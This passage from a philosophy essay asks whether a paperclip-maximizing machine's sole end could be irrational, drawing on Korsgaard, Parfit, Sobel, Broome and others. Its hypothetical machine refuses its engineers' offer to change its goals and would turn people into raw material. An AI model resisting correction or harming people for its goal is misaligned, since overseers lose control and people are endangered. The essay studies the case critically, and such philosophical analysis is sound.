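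Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, explain why this claim is attractive. If an end is in no way worth achieving, it is hard to see how anyone could have a reason to take a step just because the end requires it. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, adds that wanting an end differs from willing it. A woman who wants to be healthy may find that she also wants to exercise, but only making health her end gives her a reason to exercise. If she has no reason to adopt that end, she has no reason to exercise either.

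The claim oddly implies that if no principle supports making paperclips, the paperclip maximizer has no reason to acquire wire, so it makes no instrumental mistake when it intends to make paperclips but neglects to get any wire. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, describes a "moralizing tendency" to think that instrumental requirements arise only for some ends. But Kant's distracted murderer seems just as incoherent as his distracted physician, and the wide-scope requirement explains this without any principle about which ends to adopt.

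Even if the instrumental principle must be paired with a principle about which ends to adopt, that second principle need not be moral. Kant describes a principle of self-love, on which people should satisfy their inclinations because doing so will make them happy. Another candidate is "pursue whatever you most want", which the maximizer already follows. Korsgaard would reject this last principle as a source of reasons, but she needs a further argument to do so.

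Jean Hampton made a related point against those who accept only the instrumental principle because they distrust objective norms. The principle is itself an objective norm, since it applies to people whether or not they care about complying with it. Distrust of objective norms is therefore no reason to accept the instrumental principle alone. However, a consistent sceptic can reject the instrumental principle too, and Wallace and Kiesewetter suggest that Hume may have done so.

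### From choosing an end to valuing humanity

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard tries to identify something that every agent must value. She starts from the human ability to notice a desire, step back from it and ask whether it is a reason to act. "Humanity", in the sense she takes from Kant, means the capacity to determine one's ends through rational choice. With some help from the summary that Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, gives of her earlier work, we can set out the argument in four steps:

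1. An agent that acts on an end must treat it as worth pursuing.
2. The objects of our inclinations mostly have no worth of their own. They get it from the agent's choosing them.
3. So the agent must value its own capacity to choose.
4. So it must value that capacity in everyone.

Under this conclusion, an agent could rationally make paperclips but not have them as its only final end, because it would also have to value people for their own sake.

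The first step may not apply to the maximizer. A program could rank plans by how many paperclips it expects from each and carry out the best one, without ever representing paperclips as worth making. Korsgaard herself thinks that other animals act without assessing the grounds of their actions, and that their instincts serve as the laws of their nature. A machine might resemble them in this way and still plan far better than any human being. Korsgaard could deny that it was a rational agent, but then her argument would give it no reason to change. Suppose instead that the machine does reflect, and judges that paperclips are worth making.

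The machine could still reject the second step by believing that paperclips are valuable in themselves, as some people believe wilderness is. Korsgaard denies that anything has value in this way. She thinks we should explain value in terms of valuing. If she is right, the machine's theory of value is false, but it does not conflict with the machine's other attitudes, any more than a mistaken theory of gravity would.

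Street, as a Humean constructivist, can accept the second step's account of value and still resist the argument. Korsgaard thinks reflection on our reasons continues until it reaches something that gives worth to everything else. In one of her examples, a lawyer could suppress a valid will so that a fortune goes to medical research instead of a worthless nephew. The lawyer disapproves of injustice, but she believes this is only because injustice is usually harmful, and here it would be useful. She sets her disapproval aside, but she can then ask why she should care about usefulness, and so on.

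Street replies that we question some of our values by relying on others. A woman may ask whether her ambition is worth what her family loses because of it, and her concern for her family helps her answer. If she set aside all her values at once and asked whether to value anything, she would have no standard for answering. On this view, an agent doesn't need a source of worth behind all its values. When the maximizer asks whether to go on valuing paperclips, it should continue by the only standard it has. A Kantian can insist that this is too little reflection, but needs to say what standard further reflection would use.

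Korsgaard reports that readers have raised a different objection to the third step, that the condition of all value need not itself be valuable. A judge can make someone legally married without being married herself, so an agent might likewise make its ends valuable without having value. Korsgaard now answers that she does not need a general principle about conditions. She argues that we normally show that we value people by treating what they choose or care about as important, so someone who treats her own interests as important only because they are hers shows that she values herself.

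This fits some ends well. A man who does crosswords only because he enjoys them would lose little if he came to enjoy chess instead. But the maximizer would refuse if its engineers offered to make it want grains of sand, which are already plentiful, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. If paperclips mattered to it only because it wanted them, it would have no objection, since sand would matter just as much after the change. It also values its capacity to choose only as a means, so it would melt down its own processors if that were the best way to make more paperclips.

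Many human commitments resemble the maximizer's in this respect. A father would refuse a drug that made him care about orchids instead of his daughter, because he doesn't think she matters merely because he cares about her. Korsgaard can reply that his caring is the source of her importance in his deliberation, whatever he believes. This may be true, but it is a claim about where value comes from, and someone can reject it without having conflicting attitudes.

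### Why consistency does not extend to everyone

Even if the machine values its own capacity to choose, it might still ask why it should value anyone else's. Korsgaard concedes in *The Sources of Normativity* that consistency alone will not answer this. If my humanity makes my desires reasons for me, consistency requires me to admit that yours makes your desires reasons for you, but it doesn't require me to treat your desires as reasons for me.

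Korsgaard therefore adds an argument based on Wittgenstein's discussion of private language. Wittgenstein imagined someone inventing a word for a sensation that nobody else could know about, and argued that the word could have no meaning, because a word's meaning depends on rules for using it. Korsgaard argues that reasons, like meanings, cannot be private, so another person's reasons can be reasons for us too. One difficulty is that a reason can be public, in that everyone can understand it, without being a reason for everyone. A chess player knows why her opponent has reason to attack her king, but this gives her no reason to help. The maximizer could understand human reasons just as well and use them to predict what people will do.

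Kant offers another way to derive concern for other people, from the idea of a law. An agent must act only on principles that it could will as universal laws. The maximizer can meet this requirement by willing that every agent make as many paperclips as possible, since this would serve its end better than acting alone. Korsgaard separates this formal requirement from what she calls the moral law, which requires us to act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together in a workable system. Human beings would not agree to become raw material, so the maximizer violates the moral law. Korsgaard acknowledges that her argument about the structure of the will establishes only the formal requirement, which leaves open whether an agent's law concerns the desire of the moment, the interests of its whole life, or all rational beings.

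### Coherence as a condition of agency

In her later work, Korsgaard defends constitutivism, the view that certain requirements bind every agent because they are part of what it is to act. Korsgaard derives both the instrumental principle and the formal requirement to act on a law from the idea that a rational will is a cause:

1. To will an end is to set oneself to bring it about, which means making oneself its cause.
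2. The means to an end are the causes available to the agent. An agent that wills the end must therefore will the means.
3. A cause operates according to some law, so the agent needs a law that determines what it does.
4. If something outside the agent imposed that law, the results would not be the agent's own doing. The agent must therefore act on a law that it gives itself.

The first two steps explain how an action can be effective, and the last two explain how it can be the agent's own. Korsgaard uses the parallel against Kant. In a footnote, Kant imagined "the most rational being of this world" working out how to satisfy its inclinations as fully as possible without ever suspecting that there was a moral law. This being closely resembles the paperclip maximizer. Kant thought it was possible because he believed instrumental reasons get their force from inclination. Korsgaard answers that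 inclination cannot explain even those reasons, and that a being subject to one requirement is subject to both.

The parallel supports at most the claim that autonomy, or acting on a law of one's own, is part of agency. Korsgaard says that Kant still had to connect autonomy to morality by showing that the laws we should give ourselves are those we would accept for anyone in our circumstances. The maximizer can accept "make paperclips" as a law for anyone in its circumstances, so even this connection would not exclude its end unless the agent also had to take other people's agreement into account.

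A Kantian might object that the machine's law is not its own because its builders chose it. But people get many of their values from their parents, and Korsgaard doesn't think this prevents them from acting autonomously. If a law is an agent's own when the agent endorses it on reflection, a reflective maximizer's law could be its own. Korsgaard also reports Kant's view that nobody can autonomously will a principle that ranks self-love above morality, so outside influences must partly explain why people act on such a principle. That view would count against the maximizer only if we already knew that a self-given law has to be moral.

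David Enoch objects to the whole strategy in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose that only something that aims at autonomy counts as an agent, and only what meets the relevant standard counts as an action. Enoch asks why he should care about being an agent. He could instead be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks that aim. Similarly, the rules and aim of chess may determine what counts as playing it, but they do not give anyone a reason to play.

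Constitutivists answer that we can't quit being agents the way we can quit playing chess. Even someone who asks whether to be an agent is deliberating, and so exercising agency. To illustrate, Korsgaard imagines that a device implanted in your brain controls what you think. You decide to spend the morning working, realize that the device must have produced this decision, and go shopping instead in rebellion. Then you realize that the device produced that decision too. Trying to outguess the device can't help you decide what to do, so you have to ignore it and choose as though you were free.

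This seems right about deliberation, but it leaves part of Enoch's question unanswered. Being unable to leave a chess game would not give someone a reason to win it. Korsgaard can reply that every reason we recognize already comes from within agency, so there is no standpoint outside agency from which to demand one. That reply is most convincing for creatures who deliberate as she describes. A maximizer that selects plans without asking whether its end is justified would not be an agent in her sense, so it would not need to escape from agency.

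This creates a dilemma for using constitutivism against the maximizer. If being an agent requires only predicting, planning and choosing effective means, then the machine is an agent, but nothing yet follows about its end. If being an agent also requires valuing humanity, then the end may be incompatible with agency, but the machine can still make paperclips without being an agent. Even if it were an agent, violating a constitutive standard would not necessarily stop it from functioning. Korsgaard allows that an attempt to will something can fail to meet the standards of willing. She has to, because no one could do better by following standards that every attempt already met.

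### Reasons built out of coherence

In *Moral Reason* (2014), Julia Markovits starts from a view many Humeans share, that an agent's reasons depend on its ends, and argues for a Kantian conclusion. She holds that the relevant ends are those the agent would have if its attitudes were fully coherent, and that coherence requires an agent that values any end to value humanity too. She argues that an agent that takes its own ends to matter must value itself as their source, and has no good ground for denying the same value to others.

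The first part of this theory reduces substantive rationality to structural rationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such views, an agent has a reason to do something if it would be motivated to do it once its attitudes had been corrected for structural irrationality. Smith's 1994 theory has the same form. Kiesewetter and Lord go in the opposite direction and explain incoherence in terms of reasons. Reducing substantive rationality to structural rationality could provide moral reasons that apply to everyone without any values that exist independently of agents. If Markovits is right, the maximizer and Gibbard's Caligula both have a reason to respect people, even though neither has ever wanted to.

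Eric Sampson objects that an incoherent agent can usually become coherent in several ways. Suppose a maximizer comes to hold three beliefs:

- Making paperclips is worth doing.
- Nothing is worth doing unless it gets its worth from an agent whose capacity to choose has value.
- No agent's capacity to choose has value.

These beliefs cannot all be true, and rejecting any one of them removes the inconsistency. If the machine rejects the third, it accepts that some agent's capacity to choose has value, which is the result Markovits wants, at least for that agent. If it rejects the second, it can go on making paperclips. If it rejects the first, it no longer thinks paperclips are worth making, but it still doesn't have to value anyone.

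The machine's reasons then depend on which way of becoming coherent we consider. If it has a reason only when every way would produce the relevant motive, it may have very few reasons. If one way is enough, it may have reasons for almost anything, including respecting people and melting down their cars. Sampson's objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, is that the theory either leaves our reasons radically indeterminate or generates too many.

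Kantians can rule out one of the three corrections. Korsgaard argues that an agent has to treat something as a reason to act at all, so the machine could not reject the worth of every end and still act. But her argument does not stop the machine from rejecting the second belief. To rule that out, Markovits would have to show that coherence requires the second belief, or that the machine has some better ground for keeping it.

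Worsnip has a more general objection to reducing reasons to coherence. According to Wallace and Kiesewetter, he doubts that such a theory can preserve our ordinary views about reasons without building substantive assumptions into its description of an ideally coherent agent. If coherence means only the absence of conflict, then a coherent Caligula has reasons to torture people and none to stop. If it also means treating every person's humanity as equally important, Caligula is incoherent, but only because we have included a moral claim in the definition. Markovits can reply that valuing only one's own humanity is arbitrary, but an egoist thinks that being himself is a relevant difference, and calling it irrelevant is a judgement about what matters.

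The reduction also has trouble with reasons for belief, a difficulty the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Terence Cuneo. If Tim consistently believes that he is Superman and can fly, he still seems to have plenty of reason to change his mind, because the evidence is against him. That evidence counts even if making his beliefs more coherent would not lead him to give them up. A theory that explains reasons for action through coherence would then need a different account of reasons for belief, and its defender would have to explain why the two differ so much.

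### Whether the decisive premise is about structure

The relabelling proof does not by itself defeat these arguments, because a requirement to value whatever gives one's ends their worth would concern an agent's relation to itself. The requirement would not refer to people or paperclips, so it could apply to both a benefactor and a maximizer. This makes the Kantian approach more promising than an appeal to the axioms of decision theory.

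Korsgaard's argument depends most on its second step, which says that an end gets its worth from the agent's choosing it. Without this premise, an agent can value its end without valuing itself as the end's source. Even with it, the argument needs another premise to show that whatever confers value must have value, and another to extend the conclusion to everyone else.

A distinction in Korsgaard's *Valuing Our Humanity* helps to classify the second step. She describes George, who does not follow the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". Adding the rule to his premises will not help him, because he would need to follow it already to infer anything from the new premise. Formal requirements therefore apply to people whether or not they believe in them, whereas substantive claims about reasons can guide an agent's reasoning only once the agent accepts them as premises.

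The claim that choice confers worth seems to be of the second kind. A maximizer that believes paperclips are valuable in themselves can follow every rule of inference, take every necessary means and act on a principle that it wills for all agents. It only has to disagree with Korsgaard about the source of value. If she is right, the machine is coherent but, like Talia with her tally, has misjudged what matters.

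## How reasons could rule out an end

If a coherent paperclip maximizer has misjudged what matters, its fault is that it fails to respond to reasons. A requirement to respond to reasons leaves an agent less choice than a requirement of coherence does. An agent with conflicting attitudes can usually become coherent by changing any one of them. But Fogal and Worsnip point out that someone who smells petrol in her glass can't bring her belief into line with her evidence by changing what she smells. She has to change the belief. Similarly, an agent with decisive reason not to have an end can comply only by not having it.

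### Pointless ends and harmful ends

The standard example of a pointless end comes from John Rawls, who imagined in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Fogal and Worsnip's grass counter, Talia, gets no great pleasure from counting. If pleasure is worth having, Rawls's man has a reason to count, but Talia has almost none. She also has a reason to stop, since she could use the time better.

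The case is less clear if Talia has to wait all afternoon for a delivery and has nothing else to do. She still has no good reason to make counting grass one of her ends, but she no longer has a reason not to. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, calls a desire irrational only if the agent has beliefs that, if true, would make the desire clearly and strongly contrary to reason. By that standard, Talia is not irrational. She would be if rationality required a positive reason for every final end, but that requirement would also make harmless whims irrational, such as wanting parsley on the moon.

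A paperclip maximizer stranded on a barren asteroid is in much the same position as Talia, because it uses only metal that nobody else will ever want. On Earth, the same machine would take metal that people need, and might eventually take their bodies. The suffering and deaths it would cause seem to count against its end, and we can't say the same of Talia's.

They do not show that nobody should want paperclips for their own sake. A collector could want them for their own sake and still refuse to hurt anyone to get them. The maximizer is dangerous because it wants as many paperclips as possible and nothing else, so a critic should say that it has decisive reason not to have maximizing paperclips as its only final end.

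### Desire-based and value-based theories

Whether other people's suffering gives the machine any reason to act depends on where reasons come from. According to desire-based theories, which some philosophers call subjectivist, all of an agent's reasons for action depend on what it wants or would want. In the simplest version Parfit describes, you have a reason to do something if it might help fulfil one of your present desires. In another, you have a reason to do whatever you would be motivated to do if you knew the relevant facts and deliberated about them.

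Bernard Williams thought that reasons depend on what an agent could come to want by deliberating soundly from its existing motives. Mark Schroeder treats desires as background conditions that make other facts into reasons. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer, 2020) summarizes this view as holding that a fact is a reason for an action if, given that fact, the action would promote a desire. For example, if wire arrives at a warehouse, the maximizer has a reason to go there because it wants paperclips.

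According to value-based theories, which Parfit, Scanlon and Joseph Raz have defended, reasons come from facts that make something worth wanting or doing. For example, the fact that an operation would hurt gives you a reason to avoid it, even if you don't care about the pain. The two kinds of theory often agree about what people have reason to do, because people mostly want things that are worth having.

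Desire-based theories and their rivals disagree most deeply about final ends. In one of Parfit's examples, a man wants medical treatment to restore his health, health to finish a great work of art, and the finished work to win posthumous fame. If he wants fame for its own sake, a desire-based theory can explain his reasons for wanting everything except the fame. On that theory, a reason to want fame for its own sake would have to come from his wanting it, and having a desire does not give anyone a reason to have that desire.

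The same contrast applies to wanting paperclips:

| Possible source of a reason to want paperclips | Value-based theory | Desire-based theory |
|---|---|---|
| What paperclips are like in themselves | A reason, if this makes them worth having | Not a reason |
| The effects of there being paperclips | A reason, if the effects are worth having | A reason, if the agent wants the effects |
| The effects of wanting paperclips | A reason to try to want them, if the effects are worth having | A reason to try to want them, if the agent wants the effects |

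The last row explains why an agent can have reason to get rid of an end that is not itself irrational. Suppose a billionaire promises the maximizer a trillion paperclips if it stops wanting them. The maximizer then has a reason, by its own standards, to stop wanting them, but the offer does not show that anything was wrong with wanting paperclips. In Parfit's converse example, you know that someone is going to torture you tomorrow. It might be rational to make yourself want to be tortured, so that you could look forward to it, but the desire itself would still be irrational.

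Parfit concludes that desire-based theories are "built on sand", because every reason they recognize rests on some desire that the agent has no reason to have. I think this description is fair, but it is not a decisive objection. Explanations of reasons have to stop somewhere, and value-based theories also stop, at claims like "pain is worth avoiding".

Desire-based theories also explain matters of taste well. If you prefer one whisky to another, you have a reason to order it, though nothing about the whisky requires everyone to share your preference. Parfit and Scanlon trace such reasons to pleasure, but Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, argues that neither explains them adequately. If he is right, some reasons may depend on desires, but it does not follow that all do. The maximizer could have some reason to make paperclips because it wants them, and much stronger reasons not to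 hurt people.

On a purely desire-based theory, the maximizer has reasons to acquire wire and build factories, and its end need not be substantively irrational. Schroeder has argued that on such a theory every agent might still have strong reasons to be moral, although Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, doubts this. Even if Schroeder is right, these reasons for the machine to act differently would not come from anything about paperclips that made them not worth wanting.

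Only some value-based theories imply that the maximizer's end is contrary to reason. It clearly is if everyone has most reason to want whatever would be impartially best. But on other value-based theories, reasons can depend on an agent's relations to others, so that people have most reason to care about themselves and those they love. The maximizer has no family or friends, so if its reasons came only from such ties, it might have no reason to care about anyone else. A critic therefore needs the stronger claim that anyone's suffering gives every agent some reason to prevent it.

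Believing in objective facts about reasons also leaves open whether reasons can rule out an end. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe realism as the view that facts about an agent's reasons hold whatever the agent concludes when it deliberates, so its conclusions can be right or wrong. They count Schroeder, who explains an agent's reasons by its desires, as a realist. A realist can therefore consistently hold that a machine that wants paperclips has, as a matter of objective fact, a reason to make them.

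### The agony argument

Parfit's best-known argument against desire-based theories, in *On What Matters* (2011), begins with an agent's own pain. We can set it out as follows:

1. A woman knows that some event next year will put her in agony unless she prevents it.
2. She has no present desire that avoiding this agony would help to fulfil, and informed deliberation would not give her one.
3. If desire-based theories are true, she has no reason now to avoid the agony.
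4. She does have a reason now to avoid it.
5. Therefore desire-based theories are false.

Critics of these theories have more often complained that the theories cannot explain why a person who doesn't care about morality has reason to be moral. Sobel observes that many defenders accept this. It is much harder to accept that someone might have no reason to avoid her own agony.

One might object that the woman in the example is impossible, because nobody can be in agony without wanting it to stop. Parfit replies that she will want it to stop when she feels it next year, but need not care about it now. Sobel agrees that this is psychologically possible, and mentions people who expect to go to hell but are not moved to avoid it. The man with Future Tuesday Indifference is similarly unconcerned about future suffering, but only if it will fall on a Tuesday.

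Street instead rejects the fourth step. As Shemmer explains her view, nearly all of us want to avoid future agony, so we wrongly assume that everyone must have a reason to. If we could really imagine a consistent person who didn't care, we would no longer think she had a reason to avoid it. This claim is hard to test, since anyone who still thinks the woman has a reason can be told to imagine her more vividly.

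### Whether future desires count now

Sobel accepts that the woman has a reason to avoid the agony, but argues that a desire-based theory can explain it. He starts from Parfit's own account of pain, on which it is bad to have a sensation one dislikes, but the sensation is not bad in itself, and people have no reasons for such dislikes. Parfit denies that dislikes are desires, partly because we can dislike only sensations we are having now, whereas we can want things in the future. Sobel replies that dislikes may still be one kind of desire. He adds that someone having a sensation knows exactly what it is like, so her dislike of it is unusually well informed, and well-informed attitudes are the ones a desire-based theory can most plausibly treat as sources of reasons.

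This gives the woman a reason to end her agony once it has begun. To explain why she has a reason to act today, Sobel proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle. Under this principle, if someone will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help herself get it later. The principle gives her a reason to serve whatever she will come to care about, without specifying what is worth wanting.

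Parfit could object that a desire-based theory may restrict how people deliberate but not what they end up caring about. Sobel answers that the requirement of transitive preferences also restricts the results of deliberation, and that nobody thinks this requirement conflicts with desire-based theories. If accepting the transfer principle means his view no longer counts as subjectivist, he is willing to give up the label.

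Shemmer finds Sobel's defence of the transfer principle circular. Sobel says that following it serves the agent's concerns, but this assumes that her future concerns should count today, which is what he needs to prove. The principle also has odd results. Suppose a scholar will one day lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to getting rich. He doesn't disapprove of that life, but it doesn't attract him now. The principle implies that he already has a reason to help his future self make money. It also leaves open whether agony 60 years from now should matter as much as agony next year.

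Shemmer holds that all reasons come from present desires, but that people can have good reason to adopt stable policies about their future. For example, someone might decide before an evening out to drink only two glasses of wine. An ordinary policy may stop her from reconsidering when a friend offers her a third. But if a conversation about drinking policies leads her to think carefully about her own, the policy gives her no further reason to refuse once she wants the third glass more than she wants to stay sober. Shemmer thinks that some policies have "constitutional protection", which means that they keep their priority over certain desires even when the agent reconsiders the policies. This protection is justified partly because people often misjudge what they really care about.

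On this view, future reasons only sometimes give people present reasons. That seems right about the scholar's future wealth, but it is less convincing about agony, where Sobel's principle better fits what most people believe.

None of this gives the maximizer much reason to care about people. If it will still want paperclips next year, the transfer principle gives it a reason to prepare to make more of them. If its engineers are going to make it care about people, the principle might give it a reason to protect people now. But Sobel sets aside cases in which an agent's present values oppose its later ones, and this would probably be one of them.

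Even if Parfit's argument succeeds, it shows only that some reasons do not depend on present desires. His example concerns a woman's reason to avoid her own agony, and a machine that cannot feel pain has no such reason. Parfit also believes that the nature of your suffering gives me a reason to want it to end. A critic of the maximizer needs this further claim, but someone could reject it and still agree with Parfit about the woman.

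### Reasons within an agent's reach

A machine might have a reason without knowing it, like Broome's Lois, who does not know that her fish contains salmonella. Parfit describes a man who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to.

Kiesewetter and Lord hold that rationality concerns only the reasons available to an agent, and the salmonella is not a reason available to Lois. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this answer may be compatible with Broome's claim that rationality depends only on a person's mind, because the reasons available to someone may depend on her mental states.

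Lord also considers a harder version of the case, in which the waiter tells Lois that the fish contains salmonella, but a renowned food scientist has assured her that salmonella is harmless. She knows the fact that counts against eating the fish, yet she doesn't seem irrational if she eats it. Lord concludes that an agent who knows a fact must also know how to use it as a reason before it is available to her as one. This requires a disposition to respond to the fact in the right way.

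Fogal and Worsnip object that this excuses too many people. Their character Lewis hears the same news from his waiter but believes that all bacteria are harmless because they are "natural". He knows that scientists disagree, and spoiled food has made him ill before. Lewis is surely irrational to eat the fish, but he is no more disposed than Lois to refuse it. The difficulty is general:

1. Rationality requires an agent to do something only if the agent has an available, decisive reason to do it.
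2. A reason is available to an agent only if the agent is disposed to respond to it.
3. So rationality never requires an agent to do anything that it is not already disposed to do.

A flat-earther with no tendency to believe the scientists would therefore escape criticism, although his indifference to the evidence seems to make him more irrational. Lord has suggested that in any realistic case the flat-earther would have some slight tendency to believe the scientists. Fogal and Worsnip reply that Lois would then presumably have some slight tendency to avoid salmonella, so Lord could no longer excuse her.

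Lord's condition has an equally strange result for a paperclip maximizer. If the maximizer understood human suffering perfectly but had no disposition to prevent it, it could not be irrational for causing it, but it could be irrational for causing the same suffering if its builders added a faint sympathy for people that its desire for paperclips always overcame.

### What counts as having the evidence

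Fogal and Worsnip think that Lois's problem is ordinary ignorance. On their view, a single fact rarely supports an action on its own. Rain gives you a reason to take an umbrella only together with other facts, such as that you have to go out and don't want to get wet. Similarly, the salmonella in the fish counts against eating it only together with the fact that salmonella is harmful. Lois doesn't know that it is harmful. Someone who knew that salmonella was harmful, but not that it was in her fish, would be just as blameless.

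This explains the case without Lord's extra condition, but it raises the question of how many of the relevant facts an agent has to know. Requiring all of them is too strict, because there may be a great many. It may also be too lenient, because someone could know all the relevant facts but have good, misleading evidence that they do not settle what to do. She may not be irrational if she then fails to act on them.

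Fogal and Worsnip suspect that no simple formula will work. We may have to look at an agent's evidence as a whole and ask whether it is reasonable to call the agent irrational for not responding to it. They think this makes it harder to explain rationality through individual reasons, but they still hold that what an agent rationally ought to do depends on its evidence.

A maximizer that runs a sealed factory might have data only about wire and furnaces, and so have no evidence that people exist. If its waste poisoned a city, it would be no more irrational than Lois.

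Now suppose that the machine has read most of what people have written and can predict exactly how its plans would hurt them. Parfit thinks that the rationality of a desire depends on the agent's non-normative beliefs, so he would say that the machine's desires could be irrational even if it did not believe that suffering matters. If suffering does give every agent a reason to prevent it, a machine that knows it is causing suffering already has access to that reason.

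Misleading evidence might still excuse the machine. Perhaps its builders, who have been right about everything else, told it that only paperclips matter, much as the food scientist misinformed Lois. But the machine has also read many people who say that suffering matters, and it could treat their writings merely as data about human opinion. Fogal and Worsnip describe a conspiracy theorist who takes scientists' testimony as evidence against what they say, and call him irrational because he misjudges what his evidence supports. To say the same of the machine, a critic has to show that human moral opinion is good evidence about what the machine has reason to do. A defender of a desire-based theory will answer that such opinion is mainly evidence about what humans want.

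Whether a capable machine would respond to reasons within its reach is a further question, since even the best-informed agent might ignore them.

### Bad ends and irrational ends

Proving that a world full of paperclips would be dreadful is not enough to show that the maximizer is irrational to want one, because an end can be harmful without being irrational. The machine in the sealed factory is not irrational, even though its end leads to terrible harm. An end can also be irrational without harming others, as Talia's counting may be when she has better things to do.

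Parfit reserves the charge of irrationality for extreme cases, and compares "irrational" to "wicked" in this respect. He says a desire that is only weakly or less obviously contrary to reason may merely be "open to rational criticism". He thinks it irrational to put off an hour of mild pain today if that means an hour of agony tomorrow, but less irrational than choosing agony because it will fall on a Tuesday, since the delay might give you some slight reason to care less about the pain.

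A value-based theorist therefore has to consider the reasons for an end as well as the reasons against it. A tyrant who enslaves people to make himself rich does something terrible, but he gets comfort and pleasure, which are worth having. The theorist can show that he is irrational only by arguing that his victims' suffering gives him stronger reasons than his own comfort does, perhaps because moral reasons always override others.

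In this respect the maximizer may be easier to criticize than the tyrant. If paperclips have no value and the machine doesn't enjoy them, it has no competing reason to weigh against even a modest reason not to hurt people. If making too few paperclips would distress it, that might be a reason to make some, but hardly a reason to use people as raw material.

The theorist must also show that the machine's end is the kind of attitude that can be irrational. Parfit exempts likings and instinctive urges, such as hunger and thirst, from this kind of criticism. Scanlon uses the term "judgment-sensitive attitudes" for states such as beliefs and intentions, which respond to judgment and reasoning. If the machine wants paperclips because it has concluded that they are worth making, its end is a judgment-sensitive attitude. But if it would go on wanting them whatever it concluded, its end may be more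 like hunger. The urge would then not be irrational, though the decision to act on it still could be, just as a hungry man can be wrong to take a child's food.

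## From judging an end worthless to giving it up

Even if a maximizer's desire for paperclips works like hunger, the machine still has to decide whether to act on it. Suppose it reads what people say about suffering and comes to believe that it ought to stop pursuing paperclips. It still has only one final end, but that end can now conflict with this belief.

An agent that believes it ought to stop pursuing an end, but does not intend to stop, violates the enkratic requirement. Philosophers call this failure akrasia. Broome denies that rationality consists in responding to reasons, but he argues in *Reasons and rationality* that the enkratic requirement is the part of that view that is true.

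### From a belief to an intention

Broome's full statement of the requirement, which Frápolli and Villanueva quote, contains two extra conditions. In simpler words, rationality requires an agent to intend to do something if it believes:

1. that it ought to do it;
2. that if it intended to do it, it would do it because of that intention; and
3. that if it did not intend to do it, it would for that reason not do it.

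In *The Motivation Question*, Southwood discusses an example of Broome's that shows why the extra conditions matter. You may believe that you ought to know the president's name, but if you already know it, there is no point in intending to know it. Similarly, a maximizer that expects its engineers to close the factory tonight whatever it decides need not intend to close it.

If the maximizer thinks that stopping is up to it, two structural requirements together constrain its end, though neither is about paperclips or people. Under the enkratic requirement, it must intend to stop. The other requirement forbids intending to do something while also intending not to do it, so the machine cannot also intend to carry on. If it keeps its beliefs and is coherent, it no longer intends to make paperclips.

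The belief has to be about what the machine itself ought to do, all things considered. In *Précis* (2015), a summary of his book *Rationality Through Reasoning*, Broome calls this the "central ought". Judging an end worthless may not be enough. Talia could think counting grass is worthless and still see no reason to stop while she waits for her delivery. Similarly, a machine is not akratic if it believes its factories are immoral but thinks the value of paperclips outweighs morality, or if it believes only that its engineers ought to stop it.

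Moral beliefs can still move people directly. Southwood imagines a surfer who sees another surfer unconscious in heavy swell, believes that he morally ought to save her, and forms the intention without considering what he ought to do, all things considered. But Southwood agrees with Broome that if the surfer formed no intention, he would be akratic only if he also believed that he ought, all things considered, to save her.

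### Why the combination is a fault

The akratic machine does not contradict itself. Reisner (2013), in *Is the Enkratic Principle a Requirement of Rationality?*, compares "ought" with "necessarily". Whatever is necessarily true is true, so nobody can consistently believe that something is necessarily true and also that it is false. But people often fail to do what they ought to do, so "I ought to stop" and "I will not stop" can both be true.

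Reisner suggests that the fault is a lack of "unity", meaning that the agent is not as it ought to be by its own standards. He points out that this idea most directly supports a slightly different requirement, which forbids believing that one ought to *intend* something while failing to intend it. The two requirements can give different results if someone offers you a reward merely for intending to do something mildly harmful, since you might then believe that you ought to have the intention but not that you ought to act on it. They coincide if, as Scanlon holds, believing that you ought to intend something is just believing that you ought to do it.

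### Keeping the end and dropping the belief

On the wide-scope reading, the maximizer could also comply by dropping its belief that it ought to stop. A disposition to avoid akrasia might even work this way. As Southwood points out, an agent that believes it ought to do something but does not yet intend to do it might question its grounds so relentlessly that it loses the belief.

Whether the machine may drop the belief depends on its evidence. If the evidence strongly supports the belief, dropping it would be substantively irrational, and the machine can be both coherent and responsive to its evidence only by intending to stop. But if the belief rests entirely on a message and the machine discovers that a rival manufacturer forged it, the machine should drop the belief and can then go on making paperclips. In both cases, the machine is equally incoherent until it drops the belief or intends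 to stop.

The belief need not be true. Way (2021) describes someone who is late for an appointment, decides that being a little later won't matter much, concludes that he ought to stop at a deli, and forms the intention to stop there. He may have misjudged the pros and cons, but the last step still seems like good reasoning. Suppose that a desire-based theory of reasons is correct and the maximizer has no reason to stop. It might still have good but misleading evidence for a value-based theory, and so reasonably believe that it ought to stop. Carrying on while believing this would be incoherent. So a critic who uses the enkratic requirement against the maximizer has to show that its evidence supports the belief that it ought to stop, but doesn't have to prove that suffering gives every agent a reason to prevent it.

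The same requirement can favour a terrible end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. On the wide-scope reading, she can satisfy the requirement by dropping the belief, as she surely should. But if she keeps the belief and thinks that extinguishing human life is up to her, she can be coherent only by intending to do it. A machine devoted to human welfare would be in the same position if it came to believe that it ought to turn everyone into paperclips.

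An agent's evidence may sometimes support believing that it ought to do something it has decisive reason not to do. Suppose that a machine's otherwise reliable builders have told it that only paperclips matter, so its evidence supports believing that it ought to melt down an occupied ship. Suppose also that it knows this would kill the people on board, and that their deaths give it a decisive reason not to do it. The machine cannot believe what its evidence supports, intend what its reasons support and also be coherent. Worsnip has argued that structural and substantive rationality can conflict in special cases. Kiesewetter and Lord, who think that incoherence guarantees a failure to respond to reasons, would have to deny that evidence and reasons can conflict in this way. They could say, for example, that anything that makes the belief reasonable also weakens the machine's available reason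 to spare the ship.

### Stopping for the same reasons

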